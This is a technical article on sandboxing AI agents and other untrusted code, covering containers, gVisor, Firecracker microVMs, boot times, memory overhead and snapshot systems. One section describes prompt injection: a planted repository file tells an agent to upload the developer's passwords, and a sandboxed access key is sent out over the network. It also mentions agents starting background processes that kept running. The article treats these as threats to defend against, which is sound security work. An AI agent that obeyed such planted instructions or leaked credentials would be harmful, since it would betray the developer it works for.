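# What strong isolation costs: startup time, images, network rules and debugging for AI agents and other untrusted software

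## How software is isolated, and where the costs arise

Software isolation means running a program inside a restricted environment, a *sandbox*, so that it can do little harm outside if it is faulty or hostile. Cloud companies rely on isolation whenever they run many customers' programs on one machine, and they now apply the same techniques to AI agents. An agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model, then repeatedly runs the commands the model outputs and returns the results to it until the task ends.

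To sandbox a program (the *workload*), engineers mostly put it in a container, behind a user-space kernel such as gVisor, or in its own small virtual machine. Containers add little overhead but leave the most of the underlying machine exposed. The other two expose much less and add more overhead, in ways that depend a good deal on what the workload does. The example here is a small job in which an agent has to fix a bug in a software project. It clones the project's repository (copies the source code from a server), installs the packages the project depends on, and runs the tests.

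### Kernels and system calls

The kernel is the core of an operating system, with full control of the hardware. It divides processor time, memory, disk and network among the programs on the machine. Ordinary programs lack this control, so to open a file or a network connection, they make a *system call*, a request that transfers control to the kernel. The kernel checks the request, does the work and returns a result. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel".

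The agent's job produces many of these calls. Git opens a connection and writes files, the installer writes many more files, and the test runner starts one process after another. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of the load that different agent frameworks put on a machine, counted only the system call that launches a new program. The median tool call (one command or function requested by the model) caused 117.2 launches in the framework MetaGPT and 51.6 in SWE-agent.

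Attackers use this interface too. If the kernel code behind a system call has a bug, a program can sometimes take control of the kernel by sending odd arguments or running several threads in a race against each other. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the Dirty Cow bug as an example. A program opened a particular system file or made a particular debugging call, used threads to trigger a race while touching a fresh page of memory, and gained control of a page that belonged to the system. Linux has roughly 400 system calls, each a possible route of attack, but most programs need only a small subset (Kerrisk, 2023, *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*).

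The *host kernel* is the kernel of the physical or rented machine that runs the sandboxes. An *escape* occurs when a workload gains access to the host or to someone else's sandbox. Comparing sandboxes therefore requires looking at which code the agent's commands reach first and what must fail before they reach the host.

### Containers

A container is a group of processes that the host kernel isolates from other processes, although they all share that kernel. Tools such as Docker create containers by combining several Linux kernel features. Namespaces give a group of processes what looks like its own copy of a shared resource, such as the process list, the file tree or the network interfaces (Linux man-pages, *namespaces(7)*). Control groups, or cgroups, limit and monitor a group's use of memory, processor time and other resources. Seccomp filters reject system calls that the operator has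 not allowed.

Inside a container, the agent's test runner sees only its own processes and files. But when it opens a file, the system call goes straight to the host kernel, which every other container on the machine also uses. One exploitable bug in the part of the kernel it can reach is enough to let it escape. gVisor's developers, who have an alternative to promote, describe the workload as "only one system call away from host compromise". Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* identifies a second weak spot, the container runtime, which starts and manages containers. The runtime often runs with high privileges, and a flaw in it can also allow an escape.

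Operators filter out dangerous system calls, which helps, but a filter tight enough to protect the kernel well will break some programs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which Amazon Web Services (AWS) engineers described their virtual machine software of that name, reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224, plus 52 variants of a catch-all call named ioctl. Choosing a filter is harder for agents, because nobody knows in advance which tools a given project's tests will start. According to the paper, filters can still remove a meaningful part of the exposure, since the rarely used calls probably hold more of the bugs. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes it as only a tool for people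 who build sandboxes.

### User-space kernels

A user-space kernel is a program that runs without a real kernel's privileges and handles a workload's system calls, so that few of them reach the host. The best-known one is gVisor, an open-source project from Google. Its main component, the Sentry, reimplements much of Linux in Go, a language that rules out a large class of memory errors. The Sentry has its own process table, memory management, file systems and network code.

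Suppose the test runner requests its own process number. The Sentry intercepts the call and returns the number from its own table, so the host kernel never receives the request. Reading a file from disk takes more steps. The Sentry gets a handle to the file from a companion process called the Gofer, which manages the files, and then makes its own read call to the host kernel. No system call passes through unchanged, so the agent's code cannot choose the exact arguments that the host kernel receives.

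An attacker who starts from the test runner must first exploit the Sentry. gVisor confines the Sentry with namespaces and a strict system-call filter, so the attacker then needs a second exploit, against the host kernel, through the few system calls the filter allows. The two kernels share no code, so a single bug is unlikely to compromise both. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* therefore treats a Sentry exploit by itself as notable but not as an escape. The drawback of reimplementing the kernel, discussed in the Google Kubernetes Engine case, is that workloads cannot use any kernel feature gVisor's developers have not rebuilt.

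### Virtual machines and microVMs

A virtual machine is a computer made in software, with virtual processors, memory and devices, and it runs its own operating-system kernel, the *guest kernel*. A *hypervisor* is the software that creates and controls virtual machines. On Linux, KVM and a *virtual machine monitor* (VMM) share this work. KVM is part of the host kernel and uses special features of the processor to run the guest's instructions directly while confining them to the guest's memory. The VMM is an ordinary program on the host, such as QEMU or Firecracker. It creates the machine and its virtual processors by sending commands to KVM, then emulates devices such as a disk and a network card. A *microVM* is a virtual machine with few emulated devices and a small guest kernel, built to start quickly. AWS made Firecracker to run microVMs for Lambda, its service for short functions.

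When the agent's tests write a file in a microVM, the system call goes to the guest kernel. The guest kernel's file-system code works out which disk blocks to change, may hold them in memory for a while, and then sends a write request to the virtual disk. The processor then stops running the guest and returns control to KVM (a VM exit). The VMM receives the request and writes the data to a file on the host with a normal system call.

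The agent's code can use every feature of the guest kernel and may well find a bug there. Taking over the guest kernel gains an attacker very little, because Agache and colleagues designed the system to assume that everything inside the virtual machine is hostile. An escape needs a flaw in KVM, in the VMM's device emulation or in the hardware. A flaw in KVM is the worst of these, since KVM is part of the host kernel. A flaw in the VMM gives the attacker an ordinary host process, which operators can also confine. Firecracker comes with a wrapper, the jailer, that puts the VMM in namespaces behind a filter allowing 24 system calls and 30 ioctl variants. The list can be this short because the VMM is one known program, whereas a container's filter has to suit whatever the agent decides to run.

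It is less clear whether microVMs or gVisor isolate software better. gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes virtual machines as the "gold standard" of isolation, but its *Security Model* page argues that the comparison depends on what the host exposes. Some device emulation inside the host kernel is more complex than a simple system call, and VMMs often run with no filter around them. The size of the VMM also matters. Agache and colleagues count more than 1.4 million lines of code in QEMU and about 50,000 in Firecracker. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents, acknowledges that security depends on implementation as well as architecture. There are strong architectural reasons to prefer either microVMs or gVisor to a plain container, but ranking the two would require evidence from real escapes, which belongs with the work of the UK AI Security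 Institute. Neither by itself stops side-channel attacks, in which a program infers another's secrets from the behaviour of the processor they share.

### Why agent code counts as untrusted

The commands should be treated the way a cloud company treats a stranger's program, even though the developer owns the project and chose the agent, and nobody in the example wishes the developer harm.

Some of the danger comes from mistakes. The model writes commands and code that often run without anyone reading them first, and an accidental deletion destroys files as thoroughly as a malicious one. Another danger comes from a project's dependencies, which contain code by many authors whom neither the developer nor the agent has vetted. Package installers commonly let that code run during installation, and the tests run more of it afterwards, so a tampered package gets whatever access the agent has.

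The danger specific to agents is *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read. A file in the cloned repository might contain an instruction to upload the developer's passwords. The model receives that instruction as text alongside the developer's own request and may act on it. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, assumes that somebody will manipulate an agent into running malicious shell commands, so it puts each agent behind gVisor to keep those commands from reaching other containers' files or the host. The design draws on earlier case studies in which agents ran arbitrary file-system commands and started background processes that kept running.

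The kernel boundary protects against only some attacks. If the sandbox contains an access key for the repository, a planted instruction can make the agent send the key to a stranger over the network. This exploits no bug, so a stronger kernel boundary would not prevent it. Google Cloud's documentation warns that databases and other services the sandbox can reach are outside its boundary and need their own protection. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a microVM system for agents, puts only a placeholder for the key in the virtual machine. A program on the host substitutes the real key when a request goes to an approved address.

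### How agents differ from short functions

Engineers developed much of this technology, including Firecracker, for *serverless functions*, which are small programs that a cloud provider runs in response to an event such as a web request. A typical function call lasts between 100 milliseconds and 2 seconds, according to *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of coding agents' resource use. As of early 2019, AWS stopped any Lambda function that ran longer than 15 minutes. Agents on cloud platforms can run for hours (Wu, Liao and Gu, *Tide*, 2026). They also accumulate state. After twenty minutes, the example agent's sandbox holds the repository, the installed packages and some half-finished edits. An operator can usually rerun a failed function elsewhere, but an agent loses its work if its sandbox is lost.

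The load is also uneven. *AgentLens* found that the median call to pip, the Python package installer, took about 4.2 seconds, while the median text search with grep took 2.9 milliseconds. In *TraceLab* (2026), which analysed coding agents' tool calls, 70% of Claude's calls finished in under a second and made up less than 1% of its tool time, while the 4.9% that ran longer than a minute accounted for 92%. According to *AgentCgroup*, test runs use a lot of processor time and memory, while browsing files and using Git use little. The operator has to provide a sandbox big enough for the tests, even though the agent is doing lighter work most of the time. The operator also cannot schedule the peaks, because the model picks each tool as it goes along.

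An agent spends long stretches waiting for the model to reply. Across the 144 tasks in *AgentCgroup*, model reasoning took 40–45% of the total time, tools 13–24%, and starting the container and the agent 31–48%. These tasks ran in containers, so startup can take a large share of the time even without a virtual machine. *Held While Waiting* (2026) describes an agent's step on a serverless platform as "mostly a unit of waiting", but it counts time spent on tools that run on other machines as waiting. A coding agent runs its tests inside the sandbox, so that time is work. The sandbox occupies memory whether the agent is working or waiting.

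An operator can also choose how much to run in one sandbox. Running a whole session in one microVM requires only one startup. Using a fresh sandbox for every tool call separates the calls from one another but repeats the startup each time. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter mechanism, argues that containers and microVMs are too heavy for a Python call lasting 50 milliseconds.

### Where the costs arise

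A microVM must boot a guest kernel before Git can run, which lengthens the *cold start*, the delay between requesting a new sandbox and its first useful work. Each guest kernel and VMM uses memory, and the guest may keep memory that the tests no longer need, which lowers *density*, the number of sandboxes one host can run at once. Pausing an agent or copying it partway through the job requires a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the sandbox's memory, disk or both, which must be stored and reloaded. The *image*, the package of files, libraries and tools from which a sandbox starts, needs extra preparation because AWS's instructions for Firecracker call for a kernel file and a disk image, whereas a container needs only files. Cloning and installing require some network access, so the operator must write rules for *egress*, the traffic leaving the sandbox, that allow both but keep a stolen key from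 getting out. Some projects' tests will fail because they depend on a kernel feature or device that the sandbox lacks, and the cause is harder to find when the host's usual tools cannot inspect the processes inside. KVM also needs hardware support, which many rented machines provide only through *nested virtualization*, running one virtual machine inside another, or not at all.

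## AWS Lambda: starting a virtual machine for every function

In the first version of Lambda, AWS put each function in a container and gave each customer account its own virtual machine, so only functions from the same customer could share a kernel. In 2018 AWS began switching to one microVM per function, and it built Firecracker to make that practical.

Agache and colleagues give two reasons for the change. The first was that containers separated the functions, and AWS could not use a strict system-call filter to strengthen that boundary because Lambda accepts any Linux program. The second was wasted capacity, since each virtual machine had a fixed size that a customer's functions seldom filled. If a customer with an 8 GB machine needed only 3 GB, AWS could not give the other 5 GB to other customers.

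With a microVM around each function, AWS can put functions from many customers on one host. Besides using leftover space, this brings peak demand closer to average demand, because unrelated workloads rarely peak together. That saves money, since AWS has to own enough hardware for near-peak demand but earns money on average demand. The engineers estimate that the ratio of peak to average falls roughly with the square root of the number of unrelated workloads on a host. The old design missed most of this benefit because a single customer's functions tend to get busy at the same time. By 2020 AWS was promising functions up to ten times the processor time and memory that a host physically had, and had tested ratios above twenty.

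The difficulty was the overhead of each virtual machine. A server of the time had up to 1 TB of memory, and the smallest Lambda function used 128 MB, so one server might hold 8,000 functions and incur that overhead 8,000 times. The engineers set an initial target of 10% extra memory and processor time. Conventional virtual machines also took seconds to start. Unikernels, which combine a program and the few operating-system parts it needs in a single bootable file, start faster, but AWS rejected them because customers' Linux programs had to run unmodified.

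### What Firecracker left out

The engineers kept KVM but replaced QEMU with Firecracker. They started from crosvm, Google's virtual machine monitor for Chrome OS, and mostly removed code, including the USB and graphics drivers. QEMU can emulate more than 40 devices, while Firecracker's 2020 version had a network card, a disk, serial ports and a partial keyboard controller for resetting the machine.

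Leaving out a device gives an attacker less host code to exploit and the guest kernel less hardware to look for when it starts. Firecracker also had no BIOS, the firmware that normally finds the hardware and loads the operating system. Instead, it put a Linux kernel straight into the guest's memory. This simpler design made Firecracker less flexible. It could not run Windows, and operators could not move a running microVM to another host.

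The engineers gave the guest a virtual disk instead of a directory shared from the host. File-system code is large and complicated, and a virtual disk keeps it inside the guest.

Firecracker has since restored some of the omitted features, including PCI, the standard way for a computer to find and connect devices. Version 1.16.0, released in 2026, includes preview support for adding and removing PCI disks and network cards while a microVM runs. The new PCI code has already had a serious bug. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, a user with root privileges inside the guest could crash the VMM and might be able to run code on the host. An agent that installs system packages usually has root in its sandbox, so the root requirement is easy to meet, but running code on the host also required other conditions, such as a custom guest kernel.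 Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix the bug.

### A boot, step by step

To create a microVM, a program on the host starts a Firecracker process. It then sends settings that specify the kernel file, the disk, the amount of memory, the number of processors and whether to attach a network card. A final command, InstanceStart, begins the boot. Firecracker loads the kernel into the guest's memory and starts the virtual processor. The guest kernel sets up memory and drivers, mounts the disk and launches *init*, the first ordinary program, which starts the other programs.

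Agache and colleagues say that Firecracker "boots to application code in less than 125ms". An early version of Firecracker's specification defines the limit more narrowly, as the time from receiving InstanceStart to the start of init, in a guest with two processors, 256 MiB of memory and a trimmed kernel. The limit excludes starting the Firecracker process beforehand, which typically took another 12 ms and sometimes as much as 60 ms. It also excludes loading Python and the customer's code, which happens after init.

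The tests in the 2020 paper used a 48-core AWS server and a guest with one processor, 256 MB of memory and no network card. The guest's init program only signalled that it had started. In 500 boots, run one at a time, Agache and colleagues measured boot times of around 100 ms when Firecracker was already configured, and around 150 ms when the time included starting and configuring its process. QEMU took about twice as long as the pre-configured Firecracker. Cloud Hypervisor, a similar VMM from Intel that shares much of Firecracker's code, was very slightly faster.

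The choice of guest kernel mattered far more than the choice among these VMMs. The paper gives the cost of several choices separately:

| Choice | Effect on boot time |
|---|---|
| Kernel shipped with Ubuntu 18.04, in place of the trimmed one | about 900 ms more |
| Logging to the serial console during boot | up to 70 ms more |
| Compressed kernel file | about 40 ms more |
| One network card with a fixed address | about 20 ms more (35 ms in QEMU) |
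| QEMU's default BIOS, in place of a minimal one | about 20 ms more |

The Ubuntu kernel spends the extra 900 ms partly on searching for old devices that Firecracker does not emulate, waiting for each search to time out, and partly on loading drivers it will never use. It comes with 44 MB of loadable modules, while AWS's trimmed kernel has none. An operator who installs Firecracker but keeps a familiar kernel therefore waits about a second for each boot and loses nearly all of Firecracker's speed advantage.

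Starting many microVMs together slowed them only a little. The engineers booted 1,000 microVMs, 50 at a time, and 99% of the pre-configured ones were ready within 146 ms, or 153 ms with 100 at a time. These microVMs had no network cards, though, and shared a host with 48 cores. The paper gives a maximum of 150 new microVMs per second on one host.

### Later measurements

Startup times in newer tests range from 30 ms to several seconds, mostly because the tests stop timing at different points and run different software in the guest.

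*Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026) timed the reply to a web request sent when no sandbox was running, which is closer to the delay a user would notice. The sandbox ran a tiny server that returned whatever it received. Firecracker 1.12.0 took a median of 1,055 ms, Cloud Hypervisor 1,048 ms and gVisor 161 ms, while an ordinary Linux process took about 3 ms. gVisor was not reliably faster, because its slowest 1% of starts took at least 1,186 ms, longer than Firecracker's.

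Segarra and colleagues attribute a noticeable part of these delays to setting up the network, including the virtual network device on the host. The Firecracker total is also close to what one would expect from the 2020 figures for a stock kernel, although that alone does not establish the cause. They were presenting Nanvix, a rival operating system for serverless functions, so they had little reason to tune Firecracker. Their result therefore indicates what an operator may get without tuning, but it is a poor guide to the best Firecracker can do.

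At the fast end, *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) measured 94.2 ms from a request until the software inside a Firecracker guest was ready, and 30.3 ms when Firecracker was already configured. The study concerns unikernels, so its guests probably had less to start than a normal Linux system. Brooker, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, estimates in *Seven Years of Firecracker* (2025) that booting Linux, starting a PostgreSQL database and loading its management software takes "A couple hundred milliseconds, probably".

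The most useful breakdown of startup time for someone building a sandbox comes from Depot, which runs software builds and tests for its customers. In *How we got microVMs booting in under a second*, Hasko-Nagy (2026) began with a standard Ubuntu image on Cloud Hypervisor, and the machine took 7 to 9 seconds to run its first command. Loading a trimmed kernel directly cut this to between 3 and 5 seconds. By then the kernel accounted for only 193 ms, and the programs that Ubuntu starts after the kernel took 3.4 seconds.

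The largest of these was cloud-init, which configures a new cloud machine. Generating new keys for remote logins alone took it 1.28 seconds. Hasko-Nagy first trimmed cloud-init and then removed it, which cut the boot time to 2.3 seconds. Depot also replaced systemd, the program that starts and supervises Ubuntu's services, with its own small init program, which cut the boot time to 1.04 seconds. Silencing the kernel's boot messages and giving the guest memory in larger units cut it to 0.79 seconds. In production, Depot's median was about 0.6 seconds, but one boot in ten took 1.2 seconds or more.

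Depot's machines were bigger than Lambda's, with eight processors and 16 GB of memory, and ran a different VMM, so their total startup times are not comparable with AWS's. The breakdown of that time still applies. Trimming the kernel gave the largest saving, about 4 seconds. Nearly all the remaining time went on ordinary Linux software, and an agent's sandbox needs more of that software than a three-line function does.

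### Why 125 ms was too slow

Lambda handles most requests without booting a microVM. After a function finishes, AWS keeps its microVM and reuses it for the next call to the same function. Each microVM handles one call at a time, so a function that receives ten calls at once needs ten microVMs. If none is free, a placement service chooses a host, usually in under 20 ms, and the host has to supply a new microVM. AWS judged that adding 125 ms at this step was too much, because an end user may be waiting for a web page.

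Each host therefore keeps a *warm pool*, a few microVMs that have already booted and are waiting for work. Agache and colleagues calculate its average size with Little's law, a result from the study of queues:

pool size = creation rate × creation time

A host that starts 8 new microVMs a second, each taking 0.125 seconds to boot, needs 8 × 0.125 = 1 spare. When a request takes the spare, the host starts booting a replacement, which is ready 0.125 seconds later, just as the next request arrives. If each boot took one second, the same demand would require eight spares, all holding memory while idle. Fast boots therefore save money by reducing idle memory, even when no user ever waits for a boot.

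Agent platforms can have much sharper peaks. AWS lists reinforcement learning among the uses of its newer microVM service. In this kind of training, an agent attempts tasks many times, with a fresh environment for each attempt. Suppose a platform usually starts 2 sandboxes a second, but a training round requires 400 within two seconds, or 200 a second. At 125 ms per boot, the platform needs an average of 0.25 spare microVMs for its usual demand and 25 for the burst. At the 1.055 seconds that Segarra and colleagues measured, it needs 211 for the burst.

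Even these figures are low, because the formula gives an average for requests that arrive steadily. If all 400 requests arrived at once, the platform would need 400 spares to serve them all without a wait, and it would have to keep those spares running through quiet periods. That expense is hard to justify for a training run, where nobody is watching and a delay of a few seconds does no harm, but a person who has just opened a coding assistant is more likely to notice the delay.

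The formula also assumes a fixed creation time, but creating a sandbox takes longer on a busy host. Segarra and colleagues replayed one minute of real serverless traffic from Huawei on a 20-core server, starting a new sandbox for every request and raising the load until the server ran out of memory or delays rose sharply. Firecracker handled 43.1 requests a second and gVisor 8.62. Both were limited by sandboxes competing for resources inside the host kernel, not by memory. At Firecracker's rate, the invented burst would need five such servers, whatever the planned size of the pool. The figures are coarse, since five very different systems all scored 43.1, and the researchers probably raised the load in large steps. Firecracker's result is also far below the ceiling of 150 a second that AWS reached on a larger machine.

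A warm pool also cannot do setup that isn't known in advance. A spare microVM has a running kernel, but the agent from the bug-fixing example still has to clone its repository and install its packages, which takes several minutes. An extra second of boot time hardly matters by comparison if the sandbox lasts for the whole session. Boot time matters much more if the platform starts a new microVM for every tool call, because a text search that takes 3 ms would have to wait 125 ms or more to begin.

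In June 2026, AWS launched Lambda MicroVMs, a service for code written by users or by AI. Each new microVM resumes from a snapshot of an application that is already running, instead of booting cold (AWS 2026, *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control*). In the tests by Segarra and colleagues, starting Firecracker from a snapshot cut the wait from 1,055 ms to 69 ms, which would reduce the 211 spares in the example to 14.

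### What each microVM adds in memory

Agache and colleagues measured a memory overhead of about 3 MB per microVM for Firecracker, 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU. This overhead barely changed with the size of the guest, so it is proportionally largest for small functions. On the server with 8,000 functions of 128 MB each, Firecracker would add 24 GB, Cloud Hypervisor 104 GB and QEMU 1,048 GB, which is as much memory as the entire server has.

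These figures cover only the VMM. The engineers subtracted the memory assigned to the guest from the memory the VMM process was using on the host. This excludes the guest kernel, its drivers and its cache of recently read files, which are all in the assigned memory. The measure made sense for AWS because a customer who buys 128 MB pays for all of it, including whatever the guest kernel uses, and AWS bears the cost of only the extra 3 MB.

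The figure can mislead anyone comparing microVMs with containers. Containers on a host share one kernel, but each of 8,000 microVMs has its own copy. Linux can find identical pages of memory and keep only one copy, a feature called samepage merging, but AWS turns it off because one customer could use the timing of shared pages to infer what another has in memory. Segarra and colleagues measured total memory use by tracking how far the host's free memory fell as they started more sandboxes. A Linux microVM running their small server used about ten times as much memory as the same program in Nanvix's stripped-down virtual machine. Measuring the VMM alone would miss most of that difference.

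A microVM that is idle between calls uses no processor time, so AWS can sell that time to someone else, but its memory has to stay in place. Agache and colleagues estimate that memory makes up about 40% of the purchase price of a server, and conclude that an idle microVM ought to cost about 40% as much as a busy one.

### Disk and network speed

Disk access was the weakest part of Firecracker in 2020. The test server's disks could handle more than 340,000 small reads a second, or about 1 GB. A Firecracker guest reached only around 13,000 a second, or 52 MB, because the VMM handled requests one at a time. A single small read took only about 49 microseconds longer than on the bare machine, even among the slowest 1%, so programs that issue many reads at once lost the most speed.

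For the agent in the example, that probably means the test suite. If several test processes together read 100,000 small blocks from disk, the reads would take about 7.7 seconds in the guest and 0.3 seconds on the bare server. The guest kernel keeps recently read files in memory, so a second run of the same tests would lose much less time.

Firecracker's write performance looked better than it was because Firecracker did not then support flushing, which forces a guest's data onto the physical disk. A host crash could therefore destroy work that programs in the guest had treated as saved. This risk is tolerable for a function that stores its results elsewhere, but it is more serious for an agent, whose half-finished edits may exist only on that disk.

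Network throughput was about 15 Gb/s. A single connection under QEMU reached 20 to 24 Gb/s, and the host reached 44 Gb/s when it sent data to itself through the same kind of virtual interface. AWS had not found the lower throughput to be a limit in production. Cloning a repository or installing packages would rarely come near 15 Gb/s, because the internet connection and the remote server are usually much slower.

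Both areas have changed since the 2020 paper. According to its release notes, Firecracker added an option to handle disk requests asynchronously, so that several can be in progress at once, although the old method remained the default when the option appeared. Firecracker's developers also published a network test that reached 25 Gb/s in one direction and 18 Gb/s with traffic flowing both ways. They used the same type of AWS server as the paper but gave the guest eight processors instead of two, so the improvement cannot all be due to better software.

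In the tests by Segarra and colleagues, once the sandboxes were running, a tiny request and its reply took 240 microseconds with Firecracker, 387 with gVisor and 121 with an ordinary process. These delays are negligible for an agent that waits seconds for each answer from its model.

### Moving the customers

AWS moved hundreds of thousands of customers to Firecracker without asking them to do anything. It could do this because Lambda already replaced every function's sandbox at least once every 12 hours. The engineers changed the replacement step so that a function's next sandbox was a microVM. They began with AWS's internal functions, whose code and performance data they could inspect, and compared each workload's delays and error rates on the old and new systems.

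The first problems came from a processor setting rather than from the virtual machines themselves. Modern processors can run two threads on one core at the same time, but the threads can leak information to each other, so AWS had turned this feature off on the Firecracker hosts. (On the old hosts, AWS had instead tied each virtual machine to its own cores.) The change slightly altered the timing of customers' programs, which exposed existing bugs in AWS's own programming library and in Apache HttpClient, a widely used Java library for web requests. The two Apache bugs occurred when a program cancelled a request, in one case while it was still obtaining a connection and in the other after it had obtained one.

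Another fault did come from the new design. Some customers reported slowness related to DNS, the system that translates a name such as example.com into a network address. AWS immediately moved those customers back to the old system, then looked for the cause. A configuration mistake had stopped the microVMs from saving DNS results, so programs had to repeat the lookup over the network each time they used a name.

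The mistake was simple, but it is typical of running separate guests, because each microVM has its own operating system with network settings that somebody has to get right. Functions still worked, so an ordinary test would not have caught the fault. An agent installing many packages from the same few servers would hit it repeatedly, and its operator might well blame the package servers for the delay.

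Agache and colleagues otherwise call the migration uneventful, and report that the only software they found that failed to run in a microVM needed particular hardware. This is AWS's account of its own project, and it covers short functions that were not supposed to keep anything important in the sandbox, which made the switch much easier.

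## E2B, CubeSandbox and DeltaBox: saving and restoring an agent's machine

Unlike Lambda functions, agents keep important work in the sandbox. To pause an agent, copy it or undo its last step, the operator has to save its files and its running programs. E2B, which provides sandboxes for agents, and CubeSandbox, a similar system that operators can host themselves, do this by taking snapshots of the whole virtual machine. DeltaBox, a research system from 2026, saves only the changes inside a running virtual machine. DeltaBox returns to an earlier state hundreds of times faster, but its copies share a guest kernel.

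### How a snapshot replaces a boot

To take a snapshot, the VMM pauses the guest's processors so that nothing changes during the copy. It then saves the guest's memory, the processors' registers, which include the address of the next instruction, and the state of the virtual devices. Brooker (2022) lists these contents in describing SnapStart, AWS's snapshot feature for Lambda functions. The operator also needs a matching copy of the disk, because the programs in memory need the same files when they resume. According to *Working with snapshots*, AWS's guide to its newer microVM service, a snapshot also captures open files and network connections.

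To resume a saved microVM, a new Firecracker process loads the device and processor state, attaches the saved memory and starts the processors. Every program continues from its next instruction without booting a kernel or loading libraries again. Firecracker's *snapshot support* document gives a target of under 8 ms for this step for a microVM with 512 MB of memory on Intel processors.

Firecracker can resume this quickly because it leaves most of the memory on disk. Computers manage memory in *pages*, usually of 4 KiB. When a program in the guest first accesses a page that hasn't been loaded, the processor raises a *page fault*, and the program waits while the host kernel reads that page from the snapshot file. Each microVM writes its changes to a private copy of the page, so many microVMs can start from one file. Firecracker's *Handling snapshot memory loading* describes an alternative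 in which a separate program on the host supplies the missing pages.

Much of the waiting therefore happens just after the resume. *AQUIFER* (Hu, Li and Yang, 2026) examined nine serverless functions, each in a microVM with 1.5 GiB of memory. Over 16 requests, the functions used an average of about 5.5% of their memory pages, or roughly 21,000 pages. If the host fetched these one at a time, at an assumed 50 microseconds each, the guest would spend about a second waiting. An agent that ran a large test suite immediately after resuming would probably touch far more memory, so its first run would be slow, with nothing inside the sandbox to show why.

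### Copying a process and copying a microVM

Linux can copy an ordinary process quickly with the *fork* system call. The new process has the same memory contents, but the kernel copies only the page tables, which record where each page of memory is. The two processes share the pages until one of them writes to a page, and the kernel then copies only that page (*copy-on-write*). A program that took ten seconds to load its libraries can produce a copy of itself, with the libraries already loaded, in milliseconds.

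Forking the VMM process would not produce a second working microVM. Hu and colleagues explain that each microVM needs its own KVM objects, virtual processors, network interfaces and disks, which the host must create. Forking also requires the original to stay in memory, whereas a snapshot can be kept in storage until someone needs it.

MicroVMs that start from the same snapshot file can share the memory pages they have not changed. But sharing would have saved little of the memory in active use by the nine functions, because they wrote to about 99% of the pages they touched, and the host would have had to make a private copy of each page they wrote to.

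A snapshot on one host's disk is also of little use when the free capacity is on another host. Hu and colleagues' system, Aquifer, keeps snapshots in memory that many hosts can reach through two kinds of connection. CXL lets a small group of neighbouring servers read shared memory almost like their own. RDMA lets a server's network card read memory on any machine in the data centre, but more slowly. CXL memory is scarce, so Aquifer stores only the most useful pages there.

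On average, 82.8% of the pages in the nine snapshots contained only zeros. Aquifer doesn't store those pages and supplies a blank one when the guest needs it. It sorts the rest by replaying past requests and recording which pages the function touches. It keeps these *hot* pages in CXL memory and the others in memory that hosts reach by RDMA. Aquifer copies in all the hot pages before a microVM resumes and fetches any others on demand. It also prepares the host's side of several microVMs in advance, including their network interfaces, so this work doesn't delay a restore.

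In tests of the nine functions, Aquifer completed requests 2.2 times as fast on average as Firecracker did when it fetched every page on demand over RDMA. Aquifer was only 1.1 times as fast as REAP, an earlier method that records the pages a function uses and loads them before the next run. Most of the improvement therefore came from loading the right pages early, which doesn't need CXL. REAP was faster for a video-processing function because that function reused many blank pages, which REAP had also loaded in advance.

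The researchers had no CXL hardware, so they imitated it on a single server, using memory attached to the server's other processor. Their results are therefore weak evidence about congestion in a real cluster. Aquifer's method also depends on past requests, which suits an operator who starts thousands of sandboxes from one prepared snapshot. A snapshot of an agent partway through its task has no such history, because the operator may restore it once or never.

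### Agents that back out of a step

A serverless platform can snapshot a function once, in advance, and restore it thousands of times, so the time it takes to make the snapshot hardly matters. But an agent may need a new snapshot after nearly every action. In *tree search*, for example, an agent tries one fix, runs the tests, goes back to an earlier point and tries another. To go back, it needs the files and running programs as they were at that point. If the platform has to stop the machine to make a snapshot, the agent has to wait.

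Restoring only the files is quicker but can leave the sandbox inconsistent. Git can undo an edit, but a Python process that loaded the edited file still has the discarded version in memory. The operator could restart the programs and repeat every earlier command. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took an average of 14.2 seconds per restore in tests.

Those tests used 12 recorded searches on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Each search ran for 30 rounds, with an average of 26.4 saves and 27.8 restores per search. The researchers replayed the searches on a 96-core server, with their own installations of E2B and CubeSandbox. E2B took an average of 1,072 ms to save and 425 ms to restore, and CubeSandbox took 840 ms and 644 ms.

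Handling disk files took at most 11% of the time in any of these operations. Creating the memory snapshot took 84% of CubeSandbox's saving time. E2B had to pause the virtual machine, save it and resume it before the agent could respond again. The longest delay in restoring was the wait for the agent's first response once the machine was running, which took 61% of E2B's time and 54% of CubeSandbox's.

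Both systems already saved only the memory that had changed since the previous snapshot. An average step changed 12.2% of the agent process's memory and about 0.005% of its files. The amount of data therefore explains only part of the delay. The rest comes from stopping and restarting a whole virtual machine.

### How DeltaBox avoids restoring the whole machine

DeltaBox keeps one Firecracker microVM running and restores earlier states inside it. To save and restore files, it adapts overlayfs, a Linux file system that stacks a writable layer on top of read-only ones. DeltaBox saves a state by making the writable layer read-only and adding an empty writable layer above it. It restores a state by switching back to the old stack of layers and adding a new writable layer. Standard overlayfs cannot change its layers while programs have files open, and restarting the agent to get around this took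 0.4 to 17 seconds. DeltaBox's version switches layers in 0.19 ms.

DeltaBox saves memory using fork, which it can do because it copies a process rather than a microVM. Between two actions, DeltaBox forks the agent's process and freezes the copy. To return to that point, it stops the current agent and forks the frozen copy. In the background, it also writes a second copy to storage using CRIU, a tool for saving Linux processes. DeltaBox can then still restore that point if it removes the frozen copy to free memory.

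Saving took 10.83 ms on average and didn't delay the agent, because it happened entirely while the agent was waiting for the model. Restoring took 1.86 ms from a frozen copy or 9.29 ms from the CRIU copy. A separate process holds the network connection to the model, because fork does not copy the background threads that manage such connections.

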